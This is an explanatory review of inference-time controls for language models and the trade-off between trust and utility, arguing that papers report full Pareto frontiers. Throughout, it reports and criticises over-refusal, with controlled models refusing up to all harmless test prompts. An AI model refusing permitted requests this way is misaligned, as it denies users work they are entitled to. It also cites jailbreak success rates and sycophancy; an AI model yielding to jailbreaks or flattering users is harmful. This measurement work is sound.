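# The trade-off between trust and utility in controlled language models, and the case for reporting full Pareto frontiers

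## Inference-time controls, their settings and the Pareto frontier

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers set the model's internal weights during training, part of which teaches it to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. Operators, the people who later run the model, often need to control its behaviour further. A hospital must keep patients' names out of answers, a new law comes into force in one country, or someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round the model's refusals. Retraining the model for each of these takes data, money and time, so operators often use an inference-time control instead. This is a mechanism that changes a trained model's behaviour during inference, which means while the model is running.

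Most of these controls have an adjustable setting that makes them stricter or looser. Stricter settings tend to make answers safer or more truthful but less useful. The amount of usefulness lost for a given gain in safety or truthfulness differs between controls, and it can differ enormously between settings of the same control.

### Where a control can act

The earliest place to intervene is the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. An operator can add rules, worked examples or trusted documents to it, and needs only the ability to send the model text. The wording determines how strict the control is, which makes the strictness awkward to adjust. An operator can write a sterner prompt, but Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting has no explicit mechanism for turning a behaviour up or down continuously.

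Activation steering does have a dial. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes, layer by layer, on the way from its input to the next token. Bai, Liu and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, a survey from May 2026, give the usual recipe. A developer collects one set of prompts that show some concept, such as refusal, and another set that shows its opposite, and averages the activations for each set at a chosen layer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector:

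$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

While the model runs, the control replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A positive value makes the behaviour more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger value in either direction pushes harder.

Constrained decoding acts one stage later, when the system chooses tokens. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the control lowers, raises or zeroes some of these before the system picks one. The setting is the size of the penalty or how short the list of permitted tokens is. The two surveys in this area disagree about which models these methods work on. Bai and colleagues include models available only through a company's interface, while *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues,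 2026) restricts the methods to models with openly published weights, because the control needs the raw scores behind the probabilities. In practice, whether the methods can be used depends on how much of those scores a provider lets its customers see or change.

Other controls leave the model unchanged and check its inputs or outputs. A guard model is a separate classifier that scores a request or an answer for harm, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Under an abstention rule, the system declines to answer when confidence is below a set level.

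Finally, many models now act as agents that search the web, run code or send messages through tool calls. A tool policy determines which calls go through. Bai and colleagues mention NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit with programmable rules for tool use, and LlamaFirewall, which includes pattern-matching scanners for code in agents' workflows. A stricter policy might permit fewer tools or require a person's approval for more actions.

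### Measuring trust and utility

Bai and colleagues sort the aims of all these controls into four dimensions. Safety covers preventing harmful output and resisting misuse, including jailbreaks. Privacy covers limiting the leakage of training data and protecting user input. Fairness covers reducing systematic disadvantages to individuals or groups, and factuality covers grounding answers in verifiable knowledge. Each dimension has its own trust scores. A researcher might measure safety by counting how many jailbreak attempts fail, and privacy by how often an attacker fails to extract a memorised passage. Fairness studies often compare refusal or error rates between demographic groups, and factuality studies count unsupported claims.

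A trust score on its own is easy to max out. A system that refuses every request never writes anything harmful and never leaks a name. Bai and colleagues therefore pair it with a measure of what happens to requests that the control should have left alone:

$$\Delta U_{\text{benign}}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{benign}}}\left[\,u(Y_M(x)) - u(Y(x))\,\right]$$

Here $D_{\text{benign}}$ is harmless traffic and $x$ is a request drawn from it. $Y(x)$ is the model's answer without the control, $Y_M(x)$ is its answer with the control $M$, and $u$ is a score for how good an answer is. The formula averages the difference in quality over harmless requests. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 harmless questions correctly without the control and 870 with it, the change in utility is −0.03, a loss of three percentage points.

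The utility loss given by this formula depends heavily on which harmless requests are in $D_{\text{benign}}$. A filter against chemical weapons causes no loss on a test set of dinner recipes but may cause a large one on chemistry homework. The loss also changes with the control's setting. $M$ stands for the control at one particular setting, so an adjustable control has a curve of utility losses.

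Researchers can also choose $u$, and three options are common. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and researchers use it as a rough proxy for poor fluency. A perplexity of 20 means that each next token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from twenty equally likely tokens. In model-based judging, a second language model grades the answers; Yang and colleagues, for example, have one score fluency as 0, 1 or 2. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a drop in accuracy on it suggests that a control has damaged the model's general abilities.

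Perplexity, judge scores and MMLU each miss some of what users lose. A text that repeats one bland phrase can have low perplexity. Judge models have systematic biases, including, according to Bai and colleagues, biases toward longer answers and toward the judge's own output. MMLU is multiple choice, so its scores may not change at all when a control makes a model's prose clumsy. The same setting of a control can show a small loss on one of these measures and a large loss on another.

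### Why stricter settings cost utility

The loss generally occurs because a control relies on a signal that only correlates with whether a request is dangerous or an answer is false. Tightening the control therefore also changes behaviour that needed no change.

A guard model may well give a student's question about why bleach and ammonia must not mix a higher harm score than a carefully disguised request for a poison. A threshold low enough to block the disguised request then blocks the student's question too. Lowering the threshold increases over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap.

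In steering, the imperfection is in the vector. Suppose that the prompts showing refusal are also shorter and more formal than the others. The difference between the averages then contains brevity and formality as well as refusal, and $\alpha$ multiplies all three. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that concepts inside models are entangled in this way, so that steering one alters others. At high strengths, even a good vector may also push the activations far from anything the model normally computes, and there is no guarantee that its later layers will handle them sensibly.

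Sometimes a control fails to use a better signal that is available. Bai and colleagues describe earlier work which found that generic safety prompts often shift a model's internal state towards refusal for harmful and harmless requests alike, even when the model can distinguish between them. The resulting loss of utility occurs because the prompt doesn't use that distinction, so it is avoidable, at least in principle.

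Bai and colleagues call the utility lost to controls that work around the model (prompts, guardrails and decoding) a "Control Tax": strict guardrails block more harmless content, and aggressive token suppression spoils the writing. They describe a similar trade-off for methods that work inside the model, where stronger interventions can degrade fluency, accuracy or reasoning. The trade-off between control and utility is one of four open problems they list for the field. Another, the layering of several controls, makes it worse. Two filters that each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests will together block almost 10% if their mistakes are independent, although each looks acceptable by itself.

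"Tax" is a slightly misleading word for the loss of utility, since it suggests a fixed rate. With a perfect signal the loss would be zero, and a control can even improve answers outside its target. The loss from a given control therefore has to be measured at each setting.

### Operating points, dominance and the frontier

An operating point is the pair of trust and utility scores measured with a control at one setting. For example, a hypothetical control tested at five settings, from loosest to strictest, might produce these operating points, with trust first and both scores out of 100: (60, 90), (75, 88), (74, 80), (90, 70) and (91, 40).

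One of these is a plain mistake. Nobody should choose (74, 80) while (75, 88) is available, because the latter is better on both counts. In the standard vocabulary, (75, 88) dominates (74, 80). For two settings $s$ and $s'$ with trust $T$ and utility $U$, $s$ dominates $s'$ if

$$T(s) \ge T(s') \quad\text{and}\quad U(s) \ge U(s'),$$

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Ficiu, Lawrence and Paleyes (2023), in *Automated discovery of trade-off between utility, privacy and fairness*, state the same condition for any number of objectives, with the signs reversed because they minimise. Their subject was classifiers rather than language models, but the definition carries over unchanged. The Pareto frontier is the set of operating points that no other available point dominates. Here it has four members, and moving along it shows what each extra bit of trust costs.

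| Step along the frontier | Trust gained | Utility lost | Utility lost per point of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| (60, 90) to (75, 88) | 15 | 2 | 0.13 |
| (75, 88) to (90, 70) | 15 | 18 | 1.2 |
| (90, 70) to (91, 40) | 1 | 30 | 30 |

The first step adds a lot of trust for a small loss of utility. The last adds one point of trust and loses thirty points of utility, but (91, 40) is still on the frontier because no other setting reaches 91 for trust. Being on the frontier means only that no other setting improves one score without lowering the other. Which of the four points to use depends on the operator's priorities. Adding the two scores together favours (75, 88), while counting trust twice favours (90, 70). A researcher who publishes only the best point under one weighting makes that choice for every operator.

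Sampling error also makes measured frontiers slightly uncertain. If each trust score is the percentage of 500 test prompts passed, a score near 75 has a standard error of about two points. With 500 new prompts, the dominated setting could easily score (76, 80), and (75, 88) would no longer dominate it. The gain from 90 to 91 is also well within sampling error, though the thirty-point loss that accompanies it is not.

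### What a single point leaves open

Suppose one paper reports method X only at (90, 70) and another reports method Y only at (80, 82). X scores ten points higher on trust and Y scores twelve points higher on utility, so neither result dominates. These results don't establish that X is the safer method and Y the more helpful one, because they may differ only because one team used a stronger control setting.

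Suppose that X is the control with the five settings above. An operator could send two thirds of requests through its (75, 88) setting and one third through (90, 70). The average trust score would be 80 and the average utility 82, which matches Y's published result. An attacker who can retry will eventually reach the looser setting, so the mixture is slightly worse than these averages suggest. In this case, Y has no clear advantage over X. But the two published results are also consistent with Y reaching (90, 78) at a stricter setting, which would dominate X's published point and favour Y.

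*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares safety methods that use a model's internal activations, and its main experiments keep each steering method at a fixed strength. A wider search afterwards found a better starting balance between safety and over-refusal for one method, a flow-based form of steering, on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, by moving the intervention from layer 16 to layer 8 at the same strength. The researchers kept their original configuration for the main results and treated the search as a sensitivity check. That is defensible, since choosing settings after seeing the results favors whichever method was tuned most, but it means the main comparison shows the method at a setting that the later search improved on.

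Fixing a target in advance has a related weakness. Ficiu and colleagues criticise work in which researchers chose limits for privacy and fairness by hand and then looked for the highest utility within them. They object that the right limits are hard to pick and that better configurations may lie just outside them. In the invented example, an operator who insists on a trust score of at least 90 sees a utility of 70 and never learns that a very slightly lower trust score would have allowed a utility of 75.

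Verbal descriptions of the trade-off are too imprecise to replace measurements. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), which proposes a steering method for specialised models, suggests that applications with stricter safety needs could raise the steering strength "at a modest capability cost". Readers could take "modest" to mean the step that lowers capability by two points or the one that lowers it by eighteen. Only safety and capability figures reported together at several steering strengths would show which is meant.

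This is why Si and colleagues ask researchers to report "full frontier points instead of single best scores", and why Yang and colleagues vary the strength of each adjustable steering method and plot the results as a curve. Two such curves can still cross, so that X is better at low levels of trust and Y at high ones. Ranking them then requires deciding which levels matter.

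## Twenty-seven papers and eight methods compared at fixed settings

Si and colleagues base their call for full frontiers on a review of 27 papers on training-free methods and a re-evaluation of eight such methods on four models. They define a training-free method as one that needs no gradient-based optimisation, either of the language model or of anything attached to it, which excludes trained guard models. Almost all of the methods in the 27 papers control the model at inference time, but one edits the model's weights once in advance.

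### What the 27 papers measured

Si and colleagues count 22 of the 27 papers as trying to reduce unsafe outputs or jailbreaks, though the entries in their overview table add up to 23. Eight papers aim at truthfulness and two at bias, in some cases alongside safety. Over-refusal is the obvious way for a safety control to do damage, yet the overview marks a test for it in only five papers. Timing explains part of this, since researchers introduced the idea of over-refusal in late 2023 and nine of the papers date from that year. But 13 of the 18 papers from 2024 and 2025 also have no such test.

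Just eight papers report running time, and two of those also report memory use. Only about half of the methods have results on models with more than roughly 12 billion parameters.

Most of the papers measure utility, but they use different datasets. The review lists 36 utility datasets in total and none for three of the papers. MMLU is the most common, with ten papers, followed by AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, with eight. No other utility dataset appears in more than four papers. The safety datasets vary too, and Si and colleagues note that they reflect different ideas of what is unsafe, such as harmful content or copyright violations. A reader therefore can't plot one operating point from each of two papers on the same axes, even if both papers report a trust score and a utility score.

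### The re-evaluation and its settings

To get comparable numbers, Si and colleagues ran everything themselves. Four of their eight methods change the prompt:

- The default system prompt of Llama 2, a set of standing instructions to be safe and accurate.
- SAGE, which has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering it.
- Goal Prioritization, which adds a policy statement and two examples, one of a harmless question answered and one of a harmful question refused.
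- Intention Analysis, which spends a separate turn on working out what the user wants.

Two methods change the model's activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a steering vector, here for refusal (CAA-R) or for sycophancy (CAA-H), the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Spectral editing of activations (SEA) projects activations towards directions found in good examples and away from those found in bad ones, with one version for truthfulness (SEA-T) and one for bias (SEA-B).

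The last two methods act on token probabilities. DoLa compares the predictions of a model's final layer with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour, then penalises the tokens that this prompt makes more likely.

Si and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. For safety, they counted refusals of harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and measured how often jailbreaks from two automatic generators, GCG and AutoDAN, succeeded. They tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, whose questions cover popular misconceptions, and bias with BBQ, whose questions invite stereotyped answers. For utility, they used MMLU and two sets of open-ended instructions, with another language model grading the answers from 1 to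 10. They measured over-refusal as the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. They used up to 1,000 items for each multiple-choice test and up to 200 for the others.

Almost every method ran at one setting. The prompting methods used their inventors' default templates. For CAA, Si and colleagues followed earlier work and added the vectors at layer 13 with a strength of 2 on the three smaller models, and at layer 69 on the 70B model. SEA-T edited the top ten layers, while SEA-B edited the top two on the smaller models and the top one on the largest. DoLa ran in two configurations, one using the lower half of the layers (DoLa-L) and one using the upper half (DoLa-H), but these differ in which layers they use, so they show little about what happens as the control gets stricter. Some other benchmarks also fix one setting per method by design, but *FaithSteer-BENCH*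 (2026), for example, chooses it on calibration data, whereas the settings here were mostly inherited.

### Gains and losses on one model

The results for Mistral-7B show the range of outcomes. All figures are percentages except the MT-Bench grades, which are for open-ended answers. Higher is better in every column except harmless prompts refused.

| Control | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench | MMLU |
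|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 9 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| Llama 2 prompt | 90.0 | 23 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 7.8 | 52.1 |
| SAGE | 100.0 | 100 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 9.1 | 26.1 |
| Goal Prioritization | 99.0 | 38 | 46.3 | 47.0 | 8.9 | 32.8 |
| Intention Analysis | 99.0 | 36 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 7.4 | 30.1 |
| CAA-R | 75.0 | 19 | 45.0 | 80.2 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| CAA-H | 79.0 | 18 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 1.7 | 55.6 |
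| SEA-T | 67.0 | 7 | 48.3 | 86.1 | 7.9 | 55.7 |
| SEA-B | 51.0 | 4 | 41.9 | 89.3 | 5.1 | 56.5 |
| DoLa-L | 70.5 | 5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| DoLa-H | 70.0 | 5 | 48.7 | 86.7 | 8.2 | 55.6 |
| ROSE | 82.5 | 12 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 7.2 | 52.4 |

The prompting methods improved safety the most, but they also increased over-refusal and bias and lowered scores on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25%. ROSE improved truthfulness more than any other method but lost 19 points on BBQ. It raised TruthfulQA scores and lowered BBQ scores on all four models. DoLa had almost no downside, but its three-point safety gain is about the size of the sampling error on 200 prompts.

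Which method looks best depends on the utility measure. If utility means the MT-Bench grade, SAGE dominates every other row in the table, with the highest refusal rate on harmful requests and the highest grade. If utility means answering harmless prompts, SAGE is at the extreme end of the frontier. Intention Analysis refuses 99% of harmful requests and 36% of harmless ones, while SAGE's rates are one point and 64 points higher, respectively. On those two measures, six of the twelve rows are on the frontier: SEA-B, DoLa-L, ROSE, the Llama 2 prompt, Intention Analysis and SAGE.

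SAGE's 100% over-refusal rate is probably too high. Si and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, and their list includes the single words "harmful", "illegal" and "unethical". SAGE asks the model to assess safety before it answers, so a helpful answer could easily contain one of those words. That would explain how SAGE was scored as refusing every odd-looking question yet still earned excellent grades for helpfulness. It would also mean that SAGE's perfect score on harmful requests is partly an artefact of this phrase search.

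CAA-H is the clearest case of a utility test missing the damage. With a strength of 2, the average MT-Bench grade fell from 8.2 to 1.7 while MMLU stayed at exactly 55.6%. Answers also averaged exactly 500 tokens, against 311 without the control, which suggests that the model stopped finishing its answers and ran into a length limit. An experimenter who had checked only MMLU would have reported an eleven-point safety gain at no cost. The 70B model shows something even odder: SEA-B raised MMLU from 63.8% to 72.2% while the MT-Bench grade collapsed from 8.95 to 1.81. (Si and colleagues write that only DoLa can improve MMLU, but by their own figures SEA-B did so on three of the four models.)

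These collapses show that a particular strength, layer or threshold was wrong for a particular model, but they are weak evidence against CAA and SEA as methods. SEA-T lowered Mistral's MT-Bench grade by 0.3 points, but on the 70B model it reduced the grade to 1.0, the lowest possible, and the refusal rate on harmful requests to zero, presumably because the output no longer contained recognisable refusals. Si and colleagues conclude that the activation methods are very sensitive to their settings and that SEA needs tuning for each model. Their results don't show whether CAA-H at half the strength would keep most of its safety gain on Mistral with little loss of fluency, or do nothing useful.

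### The same control on different models

Even a control without a dial can have very different costs. The Llama 2 system prompt is a fixed piece of text, and this is what it did to each model:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.5 → 90.0 | 9 → 23 | 55.6 → 52.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.5 → 100.0 | 40 → 91 | 23.7 → 22.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.5 → 97.5 | 5 → 10 | 45.4 → 28.4 |
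| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 → 97.5 | 0 → 3 | 63.8 → 55.7 |

On the 70B model, the prompt raised safety by 9.5 points, but over-refusal rose by three points and MMLU fell by about eight. On Llama-2-7B, safety rose by 1.5 points and over-refusal by 51. The prompt also cut the success rate of GCG jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B from 39.5% to 29.0%, but the trade-off still looks very poor. Even without the prompt, that model refused nearly every harmful request and 40% of the harmless ones, so it started near the strict end of its range and had little safety left to gain.

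A model's starting point therefore matters as much as the control's settings. A frontier measured on one model is a poor guide to how much utility the same control loses on another, and a benchmark that averaged the four rows would hide the one model for which the prompt is a bad idea.

### Combinations of methods

Si and colleagues then tried eight combinations on Llama-2-7B, each made of one prompting method, one activation method and one decoding method. They picked the eight by hand because testing every combination was impractical. None improved safety, truthfulness and bias together. The four that included SEA-B were useless in practice, with MT-Bench grades below 2. The table shows the three they single out as the most successful.

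| Combination | Harmful requests refused | Harmless prompts refused | TruthfulQA | BBQ | MT-Bench | GCG attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 40 | 31.5 | 46.1 | 7.0 | 39.5 |
| Llama 2 prompt, SEA-T, ROSE | 98.5 | 37 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 5.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama 2 prompt, SEA-T, DoLa-H | 100.0 | 83 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 6.2 | 25.0 |
| Intention Analysis, SEA-T, ROSE | 100.0 | 81 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

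They call the combination with DoLa-H the best overall, a label that doesn't show which priorities it reflects. That combination refuses 83% of harmless prompts, so an operator with ordinary users would have little reason to agree. The version with ROSE instead refuses 37%, slightly fewer than the model with no control, and resists GCG about as well as the DoLa-H version. It scores 0.3 points lower than the DoLa-H version on MT-Bench and refuses 1.5 percentage points fewer harmful requests. An operator who fears jailbreaks above all would prefer Intention Analysis with SEA-T and ROSE, which lets through only 2% of the GCG attacks.

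Llama-2-7B was also poorly suited to this experiment. Its safety score on HarmBench could rise by only 1.5 points, and its MMLU score without any control was already at the level of guessing, so it could hardly fall further.

### Cost as another axis

The methods differ enough in response time and input length to change which one an operator would pick. On Llama-2-7B, an average MT-Bench answer took 8.6 seconds without a control, 13.1 seconds with SEA-B, and 19.3 seconds with ROSE, which computes a second set of predictions for every token. Intention Analysis adds an extra turn but took 7.9 seconds because its answers were shorter. Its average input, however, grew from 86 tokens to 553.

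Measured slowdowns depend on the set-up, just as trust scores do. The original paper, *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), reported an increase of 1% to 8% in time per token. Si and colleagues found that DoLa-L took 10.4 seconds for answers averaging 235 tokens, against 8.6 seconds for 324 tokens without it, or about 65% more time per token. The two studies used different models and hardware, and probably different code.

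They therefore recommend controls with adjustable settings that move a system steadily along the frontier, so that raising a setting always increases trust. They want researchers to publish the points along the way and to count latency, memory and extra passes through the model among the objectives, so that an operator with fixed hardware can rule out the points it can't run. ROSE might be on the frontier of safety and over-refusal and still be too slow for a service that must respond within ten seconds. They also suggest automatic searches over layers and strengths within a limited computing budget, since hand-picked settings often failed to transfer between models.

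*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for electrical engineers and computer scientists, also recommends comparing the Pareto fronts of methods in any research that involves a trade-off, partly because this preempts the objection that researchers chose a flattering operating point.

### How common single-point reporting is

The review doesn't show whether researchers usually report only one setting per method. Its overview of the 27 papers records which datasets and models each paper used and whether it measured cost, but not whether it varied the strength of the control. Finding out requires checking the original papers, and the results are mixed for three well-known ones from 2023.

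Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced CAA in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, one of the 27 papers, and published two sweeps. In one, they applied the vectors at every layer of two Llama 2 models, with strengths of −1 and 1, and plotted the effect on seven behaviours. In the other, they varied the strength and plotted how far the model's open-ended answers showed each behaviour, as graded by GPT-4. They also tried larger strengths but dropped them because the text got worse, as judged by both GPT-4 and human readers. So they knew about the trade-off and chose their range to avoid the loss of quality, but they published the behaviour curve without a matching quality curve.

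Their utility test covers three strengths, −1, 0 and 1, on the 13B model. They report no significant effect on MMLU, which is a generous reading. They had cut each question to two options, so guessing would score 0.50, and the unsteered model scored 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57, which removes almost half of the margin over guessing. Subtracting the sycophancy vector gave 0.58, and adding the refusal vector gave 0.59. An operator worried about trust would choose these directions. The opposite directions each raised the score slightly, to 0.64. The test does not cover the strength of 2 that Si and colleagues later used.

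Chuang and colleagues, whose paper is also among the 27, report one configuration of DoLa per model and task in their main results, and they used validation data to choose the range of layers. They also published sweeps over the individual layer used for the comparison and over a repetition penalty, but each sweep shows accuracy on a single task, and none plots truthfulness against a loss on another measure.

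Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with contrastive decoding, an older method that uses a smaller model as the point of comparison, on the 33B version of the original LLaMA model. Contrastive decoding gave truthful answers 81.5% of the time but informative ones only 45.0% of the time, because it often answered "I have no comment". DoLa scored 56.4% for truthfulness and 92.4% for informativeness, so neither method dominates the other. DoLa was also less truthful than the plain model, which scored 62.5%. On the combined score that Chuang and colleagues emphasise, DoLa beats contrastive decoding by 49.1% to 36.7%.

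Varying a setting that both methods share could have produced a curve for each. Both exclude tokens whose probability is below a fraction $\alpha$ of the most likely token's probability, and Chuang and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.1, following earlier work. At $\alpha = 1$ only the top token normally remains, and each method becomes ordinary decoding. Values in between would give a curve from the plain model to each published point, and contrastive decoding might well achieve a better balance of truth and informativeness at one of those values.

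The third paper, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), comes closest to reporting a frontier. In it, Li, Patel and colleagues steer a model towards truthful answers by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Their paper isn't among the 27, perhaps because they train small classifiers to find the heads. They varied both the strength of the intervention and the number of heads, and found that a score combining truthfulness and informativeness rises and then falls as the intervention gets stronger. They also plotted truthfulness and the number of "I have no comment" answers against strength, so readers can see how many more of these answers come with the extra truthfulness. They write that operators should choose the strength by trial and error, according to how much they worry about false answers.

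Their tables, however, give results for one chosen strength per method, and later researchers took the numbers from there. When Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with this method, they listed it in a single row, with 49.1% of answers truthful and a combined score of 43.5%. They left out the curve and gave only these values, which match one of Li and colleagues' tables exactly. Much the same happened to CAA. Its inventors had tested it over a range of strengths, but Si and colleagues tested it at only one.

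In these examples, sweeps were common in the papers that introduced a method and mostly covered one measure at a time, while the comparisons between methods used single points. Three papers can't establish a rate for the field, and researchers who build a method around an adjustable balance may well publish more sweeps than others.

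## Steering a model towards a concept and losing fluency

Steering rarely ruins a model's answers as completely as CAA-H did on Mistral-7B. Generally, at low strengths the model expresses the target concept a little more and writes about as well as before, but past some point its writing gets worse much faster than the concept score improves. The behaviour at low strengths follows from how a model turns token scores into probabilities. Researchers have proved part of the explanation for high strengths and only conjectured the rest.

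### How researchers build a vector and set its strength

The standard recipe for a steering vector, the difference of means, does not specify which texts to compare. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) used it for twelve concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For each concept, they had the model Gemma 3 12B write 500 texts that express it. They compared these with either 500 texts that express the opposite or 500 texts that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. They averaged each text's activations over its tokens before taking the difference of means, and steered at every position in the prompt.

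The choice of comparison texts affects what the vector captures besides the intended concept. If the joyful texts answer an instruction and the comparison texts are unprompted, the "joy" vector may also contain some instruction-following.

The strength has no natural unit. Activations are much larger in some layers and models than in others, so the same $\alpha$ can be a negligible change in one and an overwhelming change in another. Taimeskhanov and colleagues report raw strengths as high as 200. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the length of the activation being changed, from 0 to 1. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies strength by the largest activation the concept reached along the vector in its training examples. A strength of 1 therefore means something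 different in each paper, so readers can't compare strengths across them, only the resulting operating points.

### Small strengths: a linear gain and a squared cost

Let $p(z)$ be the probability that the unsteered model gives to the next token $z$. A small amount of steering changes the raw score behind this probability by about $\alpha\, m(z)$, where $m(z)$ is how hard the vector pushes that token. The new probabilities are

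$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\, e^{\alpha m(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\, e^{\alpha m(z')}}.$$

Let $T$ be the tokens that express the concept. Differentiating at $\alpha = 0$ gives the gain in their total probability:

$$p_\alpha(T) - p(T) \approx \alpha \,\mathrm{Cov}(1_T, m).$$

Here $1_T$ equals 1 for tokens in $T$ and 0 for others, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from $p$. The covariance is positive if the vector boosts the concept's tokens more than other tokens, and the gain is then proportional to $\alpha$.

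The usual measure of how far the output has moved from normal is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small strengths it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\alpha) = \log \sum_z p(z)\, e^{\alpha m(z)} - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}[m] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \mathrm{Var}(m).$$

The terms linear in $\alpha$ cancel because the divergence is zero without steering and can never be negative. It therefore has a minimum at $\alpha = 0$, and a smooth function has zero slope at its minimum.

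Suppose the concept's tokens have a total probability of 10%, and the vector raises their scores by $\alpha$ and leaves all others alone. At $\alpha = 0.2$ their probability is 11.9% and the divergence is 0.0019. At $\alpha = 0.4$ their probability is 14.2% and the divergence is 0.0080. Doubling $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.4 roughly doubles the gain in probability and quadruples the divergence, so each extra point of gain adds more divergence than the last.

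If an impure vector also promotes formal words, and formality is unrelated to the concept, the covariance in the two formulas stays the same but the variance increases. The gain is therefore unchanged, and the divergence is larger at every strength.

However, a model can diverge without becoming less useful. Some of the divergence is the change the operator wanted, and a user may not mind the rest. The actual loss of utility could also have a term proportional to $\alpha$, positive or negative, since the unsteered model may not be the best one for a given task.

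Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a squared cost for a simplified language model. In it, each context has its own freely adjustable vector, a single matrix turns that vector into scores, and concepts are non-overlapping sets of tokens. They also assume that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They measure the cost as an increase in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, and find

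$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)\, \alpha^2 + o(\alpha^2),$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs. $M(z)$ compares, on a logarithmic scale, how likely token $z$ is after contexts that express the concept and after those that don't. The formula is the divergence above, averaged over contexts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". This is true in their simplified model, where perfect training puts the unsteered model at the minimum of cross-entropy. Real models are not at the minimum for every kind of text. Still, when the researchers measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text, they found the predicted U-shape around zero steering strength in all the models they tested. This is good evidence that steering worsens the prediction of ordinary web text, but weaker evidence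 that it lowers, for example, accuracy on a medical exam.

### Large strengths: what is proved and what is fitted

As $\alpha$ increases, most tokens become more likely and then less likely. A token's probability rises while the vector pushes it harder than it pushes the average token, where the average is weighted by the current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards the tokens it pushes hardest, so this average also rises and eventually exceeds the push on all but the few most strongly pushed tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for their simplified model. They also prove that tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens within it, and that the concept's total probability rises along an S-shaped curve.

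A model can therefore keep scoring higher on the concept while using fewer distinct words. At a steering strength of 200, the ten most likely next tokens for "evil" included "murderous", "deadly" and "terror", and those for "joy" included "happiness" and "ecstatic". The strength at which a token is most likely also depends on the context, which is one argument for adapting the strength to each request.

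For real transformers, the architecture behind current language models, they prove only that the output stops depending on the prompt if a control steers every position and $\alpha$ grows without bound. Transformers repeatedly rescale activations to a standard size, so when $\alpha v$ is enormous, almost nothing of the prompt is left after rescaling. The proof doesn't give a strength at which this becomes noticeable. The other results for real models are empirical. In tests on eleven models, the share of sampled answers that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

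A different explanation is that the later layers can't handle activations unlike those from training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, state this as two assumptions. One is that activations for inputs the model handles well lie close to a low-dimensional region. The other is that the later layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation away from it. They describe the decay with a curve, which for positive strengths is

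$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+},$$

with a separate set of values for negative strengths. Here $\alpha_+$ is where reliability peaks, $L_+$ sets how wide the safe range is, and $p_+$ sets how steeply reliability falls outside it.

Xu and colleagues then fitted the curve to measurements on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each question had a matched pair of answers, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite. They measured preference by how much more likely the model was to produce the first answer than the second, and utility by the total probability of the two. Preference grew almost linearly at small steering strengths and then levelled off, while utility peaked near zero strength and declined on both sides. The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases.

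This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to. The curves have up to nine adjustable values and the measurements are smooth, so a good fit is not surprising. The formula uses only the steering strength, not a measured distance from the supposed region. It also predicts a quadratic loss near its peak, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive without such a region or any later layers to disrupt. A better test would measure how far steered activations are from normal ones and check whether this distance predicts the damage better than strength alone. The utility measure is also narrow, because it counts a loss when a model moves its probability to a third, equally good answer.

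In some models, the concept itself fades at high steering strengths. The simplified model misses this, but the hypothesis accounts for it, because the concept should fade if the later layers stop working.

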